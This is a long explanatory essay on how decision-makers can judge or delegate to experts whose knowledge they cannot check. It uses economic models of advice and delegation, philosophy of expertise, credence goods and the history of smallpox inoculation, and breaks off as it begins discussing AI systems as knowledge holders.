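Suppose that each extra unit of dose lowers the expected pressure by m and adds v to the variance, which measures the uncertainty. If he goes t units beyond her recommendation, his expected squared loss is

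(b − mt)² + vt

If he follows her, it is b². For a small t, the difference is about (v − 2bm)t, so going further is not worthwhile if b is at most v/2m.

If m and v are both 1, the limit is 0.5. With a bias of 0.3, the patient's loss from following the doctor is 0.09. Adding 0.3 to the dose would put his expected pressure exactly on target, but the uncertainty would raise his loss to 0.30. With a bias of 0.8, his loss is 0.64 if he follows her and 0.25 + 0.30, or 0.55, if he adds 0.3 to the dose, so he overrides her. If the drug's effect were perfectly regular, v would be zero and he could work out his own ideal dose from any recommendation.

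When the bias is within the limit, the doctor gets exactly the result she would have chosen with full authority, so she has no reason to be vague. In the simple model, by contrast, even a slightly biased expert has to be vague to be believed. Aybas and Callander also show that the patient may follow a more strongly biased doctor if the range of doses is small enough. A small range may contain no dose that lowers his pressure as far as she would like, in which case the dose she recommends is also the best one for him.

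This would explain why a board accepts a chief executive's strategy unchanged although it knows that he has interests of his own. Aybas and Callander cite studies in which estate agents got homeowners to sell too quickly and too cheaply. Those studies are evidence that experts steer decisions, but they do not test whether they do so in the way the model describes. The model also has other equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which neither person could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Aybas and Callander prefer this one because it passes stricter tests of which messages a listener should believe.

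The patient resembles the director more than the evaluators in the other models do, since he may know almost nothing about the outcome of any particular action. But in the model he does know the trend, the irregularity and the doctor's bias, and if the competence gap were large he might misjudge all three.

If he believes v is 0.2 when it is 1, he will think that adding 0.2 to the recommended dose cuts his loss from 0.09 to 0.05, when it actually raises the loss to 0.21. A director who approves the nurse's procedure but drops a step that looks unnecessary takes the same kind of risk.

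### Advice that also describes the alternatives

Experts often discuss the options they advise against. Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2020; journal version 2021) asked in *The Power of Referential Advice* whether doing so helps the person being advised. They again assumed a random path that only the expert knows, but let her prove the outcome of any option she chooses to reveal. She always wants the smallest change from present practice, while the evaluator she advises cares only about the outcome.

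Suppose that present practice produces an outcome of 0, the decision-maker wants an outcome of 1, and each unit of change raises the expected outcome by 1 and adds 1 to the variance. His adviser shows him an option that produces 0.2. If he accepts it, his loss is the squared distance from the outcome he wants, 0.8² = 0.64. If he takes her information at face value, he can do better by moving 0.3 units beyond her option. The expected outcome is then 0.5, and his expected loss, which now includes the variance, is 0.5² + 0.30 = 0.55. So he rejects her recommendation.

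Now suppose she also shows him every option up to a slightly larger one that produces only 0.11. To reach an expected outcome of 0.5, he would have to go 0.39 beyond that option, for a loss of 0.25 + 0.39 = 0.64, which is no better than accepting 0.2. He no longer has a reason to reject her recommendation, because she has told him a true fact about an option that neither of them wants.

When there are many options and the expert reveals only the one she recommends, the evaluator always does better than he would with no advice. When she also reveals well-chosen alternatives, she gets her way more often. Callander and colleagues found that, more than half the time, the evaluator then ends up worse off than he would with no advice. He still wants the advice because it protects him from rare disasters.

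In older models, an evaluator could make an expert reveal everything she could prove by assuming the worst about whatever she withheld. This is still possible in Callander and colleagues' model, but only if the evaluator is extremely suspicious of any option the expert leaves out, and they do not think that is natural. They conclude that evaluators benefit from rules and customs that require simple advice.

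That conclusion depends on the expert's motives and on whether the director can check her proof. If he could not check what the nurse told him about other ways of folding a dressing, he would have to treat it as cheap talk. A rule requiring simple advice would also leave him worse off if she were honest. The chief nurse's brief statement that wound care was satisfactory was simple advice, and it left out how the dressing was folded.

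## Giving the decision to whoever holds the knowledge

The director would not need to understand the nurse's reasons if he let her decide how the hospital folds its dressings. Economists call the authority to choose an action a "decision right". He can keep this right and try to learn what she knows, or give it to her and accept what she decides.

### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", but did not explain how that man would get the right to decide or why he would use it well. Jensen and Meckling tried to explain both in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992). They call knowledge specific if it is hard to pass from one person to another, and general if it is easy. A price is general knowledge, while the quirks of a particular machine are specific. Scientific knowledge is also specific, because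 someone who buys a physics textbook still has to learn the physics.

Part of the cost is easy to overlook because, after a bad decision, it often turns out that one simple fact would have prevented it and that someone could have passed that fact on in a minute. But to send only that fact, they would have had to know beforehand that it would matter. Otherwise they would have had to send it with many other facts that the recipient would never use. Jensen and Meckling argue that the cost of sending all of those facts is what matters. The nurse, for example, could describe everything she does differently from her colleagues, and the list would include the fold.

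In a market, people with specific knowledge can buy the right to act on it. Like the trader who expected tin to run short, they bear the loss if they are wrong, so nobody has to assess what they know or supervise them. Organisations cannot rely on this, because their staff do not own the decisions they make. A machine operator may run and maintain a machine but cannot sell it and keep the money. Someone at the top therefore has to choose who makes each decision and ensure that they make it well.

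If the director decides everything himself, he makes mistakes out of ignorance. Handing a decision to someone closer to the patients reduces these mistakes, but her aims may differ from his, and supervising her takes time and money. Jensen and Meckling would assign the right to decide where the combined cost of ignorance and of differing aims, including supervision, is lowest. The numbers in this table are invented.

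| Who decides | Cost of poor information | Cost of diverging aims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Chief nurse | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Head nurse | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Nurse | 2 | 7 | 9 |

Here the head nurse should decide, even though the nurse knows more. Both kinds of problem remain, so the hospital will still make some bad decisions.

The director could draw up such a table only if he knew roughly where the knowledge was. If he has never heard that the fold matters, he has no reason to assign the decision to anyone. Delegation also does little if it covers only the nurse's own work, since she already folds her dressings as she likes and her patients benefit. To help patients on other wards, she would need the right to tell other nurses what to do, and they would have to take her word for it, as the director does now.

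### Having the right to decide without deciding

A superior can keep the right to decide and still have little influence on the result. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Shareholders have formal authority over a company, for example, but the board may do what the top executives want, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

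"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" models a subordinate who investigates several projects and recommends one to a superior, who may investigate too. If the superior learns what every project would bring, he picks his own favourite. If he learns nothing, he approves the recommendation, because it will probably suit him reasonably well and a project chosen blindly might be a disaster. He then has only formal authority, since the subordinate in effect chooses the project.

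The director can do well by leaving the choice to the nurse. Suppose he would gain 10 from the procedure he would choose if he knew everything, and 9 on average from the one she would choose. If he never looks into the matter, she works hard enough to have a 90 per cent chance of finding out which procedures are good, and he gains 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, on average.

Suppose he studies the subject enough to have a 30 per cent chance of learning everything himself and overruling her. Her work then matters only 70 per cent of the time. If she cuts her effort in proportion, her chance of success falls to 63 per cent. His average gain is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.63 × 9, or about 7.0, before subtracting anything for his time.

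The superior would do better to commit to staying out, and one way to do that is to give the subordinate the formal right to decide. Being too busy to interfere has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations always leave superiors overloaded.

Approving everything is safe in this model partly because a subordinate who has found nothing out admits it. The director can't rely on his staff to do the same, since those who recommended special diets and open windows believed in them. The superior in the model also knows whether he has understood the projects. If the director were wrong half the time when he thought he knew better than the nurse, and gained nothing in those cases, his average gain would fall from 7.0 to about 5.5. Aghion and Tirole mention relative competence only in a footnote, as one of several other factors that might affect who gets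 authority.

### When delegating beats listening

The head of department with a bias of 0.05 could send only vague messages, which left the director with an average loss of about 0.016. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared listening to such a person with letting them decide. If the head decided in this example, she would always choose an action 0.05 higher than the director would choose with her knowledge. His loss would be 0.05², or 0.0025, less than a sixth as much. Each decision would be slightly wrong for him, but it would use everything she knows, much of which her vague messages would leave out.

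Here, the decision-maker does better by delegating to the expert whenever she could have told him anything useful. At a bias of 0.25 her messages become worthless, but his loss would still be only 0.0625 if she decided, compared with 0.083 if he decided without information. He should keep the decision only if her bias is above about 0.29.

He can do slightly better by forbidding any action above 0.95. His loss then falls from 0.0025 to about 0.0023, because the limit blocks her most excessive requests. Limits are more useful when the bias is larger. With a bias of 0.2, a limit of 0.8 reduces his loss from 0.040 to 0.029.

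Dessein found that keeping a veto as a precaution typically makes the evaluator worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One likely reason is that a knowledge holder who fears a veto will propose something she expects the evaluator to accept, so her proposal reflects less of what she knows.

The advantage of delegation depends on having many possible actions. If the only question is whether to adopt the nurse's fold, and the director would follow her recommendation whether it is yes or no, he gets the same result by listening to her as by letting her decide.

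It also depends on the evaluator knowing that the bias is small. Suppose three-quarters of the people the director might delegate to have a bias of 0.05 and the rest have a bias of 0.6, and he cannot tell them apart. If he delegated, his average loss would be 0.75 × 0.0025 + 0.25 × 0.36, or about 0.092, which is more than he would lose by deciding alone without their knowledge.

According to *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), listening may also become more useful when the bias is uncertain, so either listening or delegating can be the better choice. An intermediary can also affect which is better. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior official. It finds that a senior official with the opposite bias can filter the advice in a way that makes it more useful,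 so that for some degrees of conflict the minister does better by listening than by delegating.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested how people choose between delegating and listening. In their laboratory experiment, either a manager or a worker chose one of three projects, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both people wanted the same project. In the fourth, each person's best project paid that person 120 and the other 10. The manager could hear a message and decide, let the worker choose, or let the worker choose from a shorter list.

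If the manager strikes the worker's favourite project off the list, the worker picks a compromise in the fourth situation, which gives the manager 80 instead of 10. But in one of the other three situations that project is best for both of them, and without it the manager gets 90 less. If the chance that they agree is q, split equally over those three situations, the manager gains 70 × (1 − q) on average by shortening the list and loses 90 × q/3. The manager should therefore keep the full list if q is above 0.7.

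Managers who delegated shortened the list more when interests were less aligned. But managers often kept the decision, and their choice between listening and delegating showed no significant trend as interests became more aligned. Listening worked better than the simplest versions of the theory predict, because workers almost always told the truth when they and the manager wanted the same thing, and distorted it mainly when they did not.

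The worker in this experiment always knew the facts, and the manager knew that, but a director cannot assume that his nurses always do. In the numerical example, any error in the holder's own beliefs adds its variance to the evaluator's loss. If an unbiased nurse's judgement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the director would lose 0.09 by letting her decide, more than the 0.083 he would lose by ignoring her. So he has to know that she is both well-meaning and competent. This may still be easier than judging the fold, particularly if she has made other decisions whose results he can check.

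### Passing hard problems upwards

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano modelled organisations in which workers learn to solve common problems and pass the others to a specialist who has learned to solve rarer ones. If the specialist can't solve a problem either, it moves up again, so the most unusual problems reach the top. This reduces training, because only a few people have to learn how to solve rare problems. But each question takes up a specialist's time, whether or not she can answer it.

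Suppose each worker meets ten problems a day and can solve eight, and each question takes the specialist a hundredth of a day. Each worker then takes up a fiftieth of the specialist's day, so one specialist can serve 50 workers. If better telephones halve the time per question, the firm can teach its workers to solve only six of the ten problems and still need only one specialist for every 50 workers. In Garicano's model, workers generally rely more on the people above them when communication becomes easier, and less when learning becomes easier.

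The arrangement breaks down if the people at the top know less than those below. The specialist would be unable to solve the two problems the workers sent her, and her salary would be wasted. It would be worse if she also had to approve the workers' solutions, because if she wrongly rejected two of the eight, only six problems a day would get solved.

Garicano's workers also know when they are stuck, so they pass the problem up. The nurse already has a solution, but the nurses on other wards who could use it don't know they have a problem. Nobody asks her, so the solution stays with her. The hospital could make her the specialist other wards consult, but someone would first have to notice that her patients do unusually well.

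Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to a hierarchy of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). If an AI system can work by itself but has only about as much knowledge as the people doing routine work, it takes over some of that work and people move into specialist problem-solving. If it has as much knowledge as the specialists, people move into routine work and the AI handles the problems they cannot solve. AI that works by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people. Limiting AI to giving advice benefits the least knowledgeable but lowers total output.

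In this model, as in Garicano's, a problem is solved once it reaches a person or system that knows enough, so the person who asked does not have to decide whether to believe the answer. That decision may be the difficult part when the AI knows more than anyone who could check it.

### Copier repairs and car assembly

Xerox had experienced technicians judge repair knowledge. The anthropologist Julian Orr, who studied the company's photocopier technicians in the 1980s, found that they solved difficult faults partly by telling one another stories about machines, because the manuals did not cover everything that went wrong. In the 1990s Xerox introduced Eureka, a database for sharing fixes, first in France. A technician who discovered a fix wrote it up as a tip under their own name, and experienced colleagues checked it before others received it.

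John Seely Brown, then Xerox's chief scientist, and Paul Duguid estimated the savings at about $100 million in *Balancing Act* (2000). This is an insider's estimate, and it does not separate the effect of checking the tips from that of having a database at all. But the design avoids several of the problems described so far. The checkers had enough related knowledge to see why a tip mattered, so no manager had to understand it. A technician who doubted a tip could try it and see whether the copier worked.

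Nurses could also check one another's tips, but they would have no such quick test. A nurse would learn almost nothing about the fold from one more patient who healed well. The hospital would have to collect results from many nurses, and somebody would have to decide that the tip was worth the trouble.

Eureka also helped only with knowledge that a technician could write down, whereas Toyota's assembly workers can report a problem without describing it. A worker who notices something wrong pulls a cord above the line to summon a team leader. If they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work area, the line stops. The worker doesn't have to prove anything, and the team leader can look at the car while the fault is still there.

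Giving workers this right carries little risk because they can interrupt production but cannot redesign the car. Suppose an unnecessary pull costs 1 and a missed fault costs 50 to fix later. Pulling the cord is then worthwhile whenever the worker thinks there is more than a 2 per cent chance of a fault, so a weak suspicion is enough. At Thiokol, Boisjoly and Thompson had much stronger suspicions but no right to interrupt the launch.

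The best-known evidence comes from a car plant in Fremont, California, which General Motors closed in 1982 and reopened with Toyota in 1984, with many of its former workers. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reported that the reopened plant's cars had about as few defects as cars from a Toyota plant in Japan, and about a third as many as cars from a General Motors plant in Massachusetts. But Toyota's methods also changed training, teamwork and relations with managers, so the comparison cannot show how much the cord that let workers stop the line contributed.

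### If AI can carry local knowledge to headquarters

The case for leaving decisions with whoever holds the knowledge is weaker if that knowledge becomes easy to move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model what AI might change, using as one example a chain of cafés owned either by the local managers or by headquarters. Ownership matters because the two sides later bargain over the profits. A manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if the bargaining fails, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them.

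As long as only the manager can hold the local knowledge, she should own the café. Without that knowledge the café is worthless to headquarters, so central ownership weakens her incentives and gains nothing in return. If AI can store and copy the knowledge, headquarters can own it together with the café and gain from coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then show that central ownership is better if

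λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of local managers, and K is the number of units, such as cafés, that headquarters can process in one round of decisions. λ, the gain from coordination, is the factor by which the value of extra effort rises when headquarters directs a unit together with others. α, local autonomy, is the share (between 0 and 1) of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could obtain without headquarters.

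The condition comes from comparing how strongly the two arrangements reward the managers' effort. If extra effort in one uncoordinated unit is worth 1, then under central ownership each of the K units that headquarters processes counts for λ, and the others count for 0. Under local ownership each of the N units counts for 1, and each manager also gets half of α because of what she could do alone. Bargaining multiplies everything except this half of α by (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), which is about 0.41 for ten managers.

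With N = 10 and α = 0.2, central ownership therefore gives stronger incentives if K × 0.41 × λ is greater than 10 × (0.41 + 0.10). If headquarters can process five units, λ must be above about 2.49, so coordination must make effort about two and a half times as valuable. If AI allows headquarters to process all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When λ is 1.1, the condition fails even with K = 10, but central ownership could still be better, for instance if headquarters' own investment is especially valuable.

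As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, a biscuit chain whose head office used a computer system in the 1980s to tell shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This rise is consistent with their model, but a large firm can still leave decisions to its branches.

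Jensen and Meckling used the same biscuit chain as an example, but contrasted it with the department store J.C. Penney, where technology had the opposite effect. Its buyers in New York showed goods to shop managers over satellite television, and the managers chose what would sell locally. Jensen and Meckling concluded that information technology can shift decisions either way, depending on whose knowledge becomes easier to move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but expect centralisation where coordination is valuable and units can do little alone.

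Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that might keep decisions local. AI may handle rare cases and local signals badly. Communication may also be too slow. A vehicle on Mars, for example, has to steer itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. A contract between AI systems can't foresee everything, so a local system may need authority to act when something unexpected happens. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, although they think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent times.

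The economist Daron Acemoglu objected to hopes for AI-assisted central planning in a June 2023 article for Project Syndicate, two years before Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter. Even if AI could do all the calculations that markets do, he argued, concentrating power in a central authority would be dangerous. In his view, the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s happened because Stalin used what he knew to take as much grain as possible, not because he lacked information. The models of delegation discussed here cannot represent this danger, because they treat the superior's aims as the standard and count only the subordinate's departures from them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss political power, but outside their formal model.

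Acemoglu also argued that markets create information as well as using it, and he cited Hayek's remark that some knowledge by its nature cannot enter into statistics. His argument seems weaker here. Habits that nobody had put into statistics had still left traces in the chats, so the customer-support assistant was able to spread them. His argument is stronger for knowledge that leaves no trace, like the fold that no chart records.

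Neither the condition nor the list of exceptions covers a headquarters that misjudges what it receives. In the model, K limits how many units headquarters can process, and every unit it processes brings the full gain λ. A simple way to include misjudgement is to assume that headquarters gains nothing from the units it misreads. If it can process all ten cafés but misreads five, the threshold is about 2.49 again, as if it could process only five. If its mistaken orders also did harm, the threshold would be higher still. But headquarters can count the reports it has processed far more easily than the ones it has misread, so it might well believe that the threshold was 1.24 and take over the cafés.

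## Trusting a source without being able to judge its reasons

If the director cannot judge what the nurse tells him about the fold, he can still ask whether she is usually right about such things. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how a novice can choose with good reason between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert himself.

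Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have evidence that those reasons are good. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records. Goldman was thinking of intellectual experts and set aside skilled performers such as violinists and billiards players. The nurse is partly an intellectual expert and partly a skilled performer, so Goldman's list may help the director less than it would help someone choosing between two economists.

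### Arguments, and the people who accept them

A novice can seldom check an expert's premises. Goldman suggested that the novice can still watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent answers none, she probably knows more. Goldman called this "a very delicate matter", because a well-coached witness can look better informed than she is. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, adds that a good coach would teach an expert to respond confidently even when the expert had no answer.

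When the knowledge is tacit, the debate may favour the wrong person. Suppose an infection specialist who has read every paper on dressings argues against the nurse. He can cite twenty studies, and she can say that her patients do well. The director would probably conclude that the specialist knows more, and the director would be right about most things.

How much weight to give the number of experts on each side depends on how they came to agree. Suppose an expert would endorse the fold 80 per cent of the time if it worked and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that it works by 4. If a second, equally reliable expert endorses it independently, the two endorsements multiply the odds by 16. If he merely repeats what she says, he would have agreed with her whether or not the fold worked, so the odds are still multiplied only by 4.

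Goldman proved something more general. The second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(he agrees, given that she endorses it and it works) / P(he agrees, given that she endorses it and it does not work)

If he is as likely to agree with her when she is wrong as when she is right, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence that she is right, even if he agrees with her only 40 per cent of the time. If he agrees with her 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 60 per cent when she is wrong, the ratio is 1.5, and multiplying by it raises the total from 4 to 6.

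Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that followers' opinions are not always worthless and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. If the followers had tried several leaders and stayed with the one who was most often right, their number would be some evidence of his reliability, even though they repeat everything he says.

Novices also struggle to tell how independent the experts are of one another. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that scientists must constantly rely on one another, and that it takes knowledge of a field to say when they do so too much. If ten senior nurses prefer the usual fold, the director can't tell from their opinions alone whether they have compared it with other folds or all learned it from the same textbook.

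### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and accept the facts the examiners consider basic. So credentials are poor evidence of anything a person learned later from her own cases. The nurse has the same licence as colleagues who fold dressings the usual way. The director could ask those colleagues about her, but if Dunning is right that people often fail to recognise the most expert among them, they might not be able to judge her either. Levy objects that a novice who consults third parties then has to decide which of them to trust.

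A source's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund studies of their more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Because company-funded studies rarely reach unfavourable conclusions, a favourable one is weak evidence and an unfavourable one deserves attention.

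Guerrero distinguishes between whether someone is sincere and whether she is an expert. Evidence about a person's interests bears mainly on sincerity, and the director never doubted the nurse's sincerity.

### How long a track record has to be

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who cannot answer the questions cannot mark the expert's answers when they are given, but many answers become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A person who knows nothing about air-conditioning can tell whether a repaired machine blows cold air.

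This suits tacit knowledge, since the expert doesn't have to explain anything. But the record may have to be very long. Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60 per cent of the time, whereas someone tossing a coin is right 50 per cent of the time. The evaluator wants a test that a coin-tosser would pass at most 5 per cent of the time and the forecaster would pass 80 per cent of the time. The number of predictions he needs is approximately

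((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))²

The two square roots measure how much luck affects each person's score on a single question, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5 and 80 per cent. The result is about 150 predictions. On average, the coin-tosser gets 75 of them right and the forecaster gets 90. The pass mark is about 85.

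A forecaster who makes one prediction a month would need more than twelve years to complete the test. A board that considers a merger every two years would need three centuries to test its adviser. Even a completed test can mislead an evaluator who has many candidates. If a thousand people claim they can forecast and only one can, about 50 of the others will pass by luck.

Large differences in accuracy show up much sooner. Eight predictions are enough to pick out a forecaster who is right 90 per cent of the time, because she has an 81 per cent chance of getting at least seven right, compared with 3.5 per cent for someone tossing a coin. Goldman also notes that many questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor who picks the one effective medicine out of thousands is unlikely to have guessed.

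The nurse's fold falls between these cases. With the usual fold, one patient in 21 gets the infection, so the chance that 62 in a row avoid it is just under 5 per cent. If the hospital recorded who had dressed each wound, the director could run this test without knowing anything about dressings. But 62 uninfected patients multiply the odds by only about 20, and he started at 1 to 1,000, so he would still need the rest of her 200.

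Levy doubts that track records can settle the disputes in which people most need help. He argues that if a record were clear and easy to read, people would already have used it to settle the dispute. That seems right for public controversies such as climate change, where one side has paid to make the record look doubtful. It is less convincing for a hospital, which may never have looked at the nurse's record.

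### Whether the holder could have learned it

When the record is too short, an evaluator can ask instead whether the expert had a fair chance to learn. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for this. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues to what is going on or will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were remarkably good.

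Experts can meet both conditions without being able to name the cues. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who could not at first explain how. Researchers worked out the signs by asking the nurses about particular incidents. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

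Political forecasters are a contrasting case. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, since history is too irregular for anyone to learn to predict it decades ahead. (Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments did find people who were consistently better than others, but mostly on questions that were settled within about a year.)

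Feedback can also be misleading. In the early twentieth century, a physician had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease. His track record would have been excellent, and an evaluator could have discovered the cause only by asking why he was right so often.

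Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on how sure an expert feels, because confidence often reflects how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. They also think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. So the director should not trust the nurse about staffing just because she was right about infections.

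By these standards, her belief about the fold is weaker than she probably thinks. Infections are fairly rare and appear days later, and since she always uses the same fold, she never sees how the other one would have done. The director could work that out by asking a few questions. He might find it harder to judge whether an unfamiliar field is regular enough for intuition to develop. Kahneman and Klein admit that even Tetlock's result was not obvious before he did the research.

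### When the buyer cannot tell even afterwards

Levy observes that a driver can tell that his new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" in 1973 for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. The seller, who also diagnoses the problem, can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he has not done.

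Suppose a car is equally likely to have a minor fault, which costs the mechanic 2 to repair, or a major one, which costs him 6. A working car is worth 10 to its owner, and each of them could gain 1.6 by doing something else. If the owner has no way to check or complain, the mechanic does best by always doing the cheap repair, which works half the time. The owner foresees this, so she values the repair at 5 and will pay at most 3.4. The mechanic will not accept less than 3.6. They do not trade, although the right repair would cost 4 on average and produce a working car worth 10.

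Two rules could solve this in theory. If the mechanic is liable for getting the car to work, he will do the major repair when the car needs it, and he can charge up to 8.4. If the owner can verify which repair the mechanic did, the mechanic can charge 6 for the minor repair and 10 for the major one. He then earns 4 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one.

Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants acting as buyers and sellers. Liability greatly improved outcomes, but verifiability had at best a minor effect. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but did not make the market more efficient without liability.

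The weak effect of reputation is unsurprising, since a buyer who cannot tell whether he got the right treatment has little evidence for judging a seller's track record. Liability works because the buyer only has to notice whether his problem is gone. Guerrero's example is the Chinese airline officials who had to be in the air at midnight on 31 December 1999, when many people feared that computers would fail. He remarks that such arrangements remove the need to judge an expert's word more than they help anyone do so. They also require an outcome that the expert can control, so a hospital that held the nurse liable for every infection would mostly punish her for bad luck.

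### The farmer and the king

In 1774, the year Louis XV of France died of smallpox, the disease reached the English county of Dorset. Dairy farmers knew that people who had had cowpox did not catch smallpox, so a farmer named Benjamin Jesty scratched the arms of his wife and two children and rubbed in pus from a cow with cowpox. The three were mildly ill for a few days and never caught smallpox.

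In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, John Wentworth makes the same argument about a king who could not buy protection from smallpox and a billionaire who cannot buy a cure for cancer. Somebody did know how to prevent smallpox, Wentworth argues, but many others, including doctors and faith healers, claimed to know and were wrong, often sincerely, and the king could not tell them apart. A larger reward would only have attracted more claimants. If he had hired someone to choose among them or to teach him medicine, he would have had the same problem choosing that person. Wentworth concludes that people have to understand things for themselves, which would also count against handing research over to AI systems.

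The third premise is the weakest, because people who cannot judge a source's reasons may still be able to judge the source in other ways. By 1774 doctors had been practising variolation, deliberately infecting people with mild smallpox, for decades. In the Boston epidemic of 1721, about 14 per cent of those who caught smallpox naturally died, compared with about 2 per cent of those who had been variolated. Nobody needed medical training to compare those figures, and Louis XVI had himself variolated within weeks of his grandfather's death.

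Vaccination later spread in much the same way. In 1796 the physician Edward Jenner gave cowpox to a boy, then tried to infect him with smallpox and failed. Jesty's son Robert took the same test in London in 1805, about thirty years after his father had scratched cowpox into his arm. Neither Jenner nor Jesty could have explained why cowpox protected people, since viruses were unknown for most of another century, so they persuaded people by showing that it did.

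These results were also far stronger evidence than the nurse's. Suppose variolation produces sores in 95 per cent of unprotected people and 5 per cent of protected ones. Each treated person who gets no sores multiplies the odds that the treatment works by 19. Three such people would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 7 to 1. The king could have screened a thousand rival remedies this way, by trying each on one person and repeating the test for those that passed. That would have taken about 1,050 tests, though variolation would have killed around twenty of the volunteers.

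So people can buy knowledge from strangers if they can pay for a quick and decisive test. Wentworth's argument holds better where no such test exists, or where nobody thinks to ask the question. It also holds for people who need the knowledge before the test has been done. Louis XV, for example, died of smallpox 22 years before Jenner's experiment.

### Reasons that outsiders can follow

Organisations often require experts they cannot judge to justify their decisions. C. Thi Nguyen argued in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021) that this can destroy what makes experts useful, because many of an expert's real reasons make sense only to people with similar training. An expert who has to satisfy outsiders can deceive them by inventing a justification they will accept, or she can make only the decisions she can justify in their terms. The second option is honest, but the public no longer benefits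 from the part of her judgement that it could not follow.

Suppose a hospital requires nurses to give a reason from a printed list whenever they depart from the standard procedure, and "the patient looked wrong to me" is not on the list. A careful nurse will soon depart from the procedure less often. She still has her knowledge but stops using it, whereas Stein's loan officers stopped gathering knowledge that they could not pass on.

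Experts who never have to justify themselves can hide incompetence and favouritism. Nguyen accepts this, and calls transparency a form of surveillance partly because surveillance does catch people. A public inquiry found in 2001 that between 30 and 35 more babies had died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary from 1991 to 1995 than expected at a typical English unit. An anaesthetist there had been collecting figures and raising concerns for years.

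A count of deaths exposed the problem at Bristol, and the surgeons' reasons would not have. This suggests asking experts for their results instead of their reasons, though counting results can also change experts' decisions. In *Is More Information Better?*, David Dranove and colleagues (2003) studied New York and Pennsylvania after they began to publish death rates for heart surgery. Surgeons and hospitals became more selective about whom they operated on, and sicker patients ended up worse off.

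The director could reduce this danger by adjusting the nurse's infection figures for how ill her patients were, and then let her fold dressings as she likes. He cannot make a similar check when a ward manager promotes a friend and says that she has a feel for people, because no later count would show whether she was right. He has to either demand reasons, which may distort her judgement, or accept a decision that may be favouritism.

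## AI systems as holders of knowledge their overseers lack

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read it all. The largest version has 405 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or about one for every 37 tokens. That is too few to store most of the text word for word, so the model keeps a compressed trace of it, a little like the strong impression a nurse has after seeing 200 patients.

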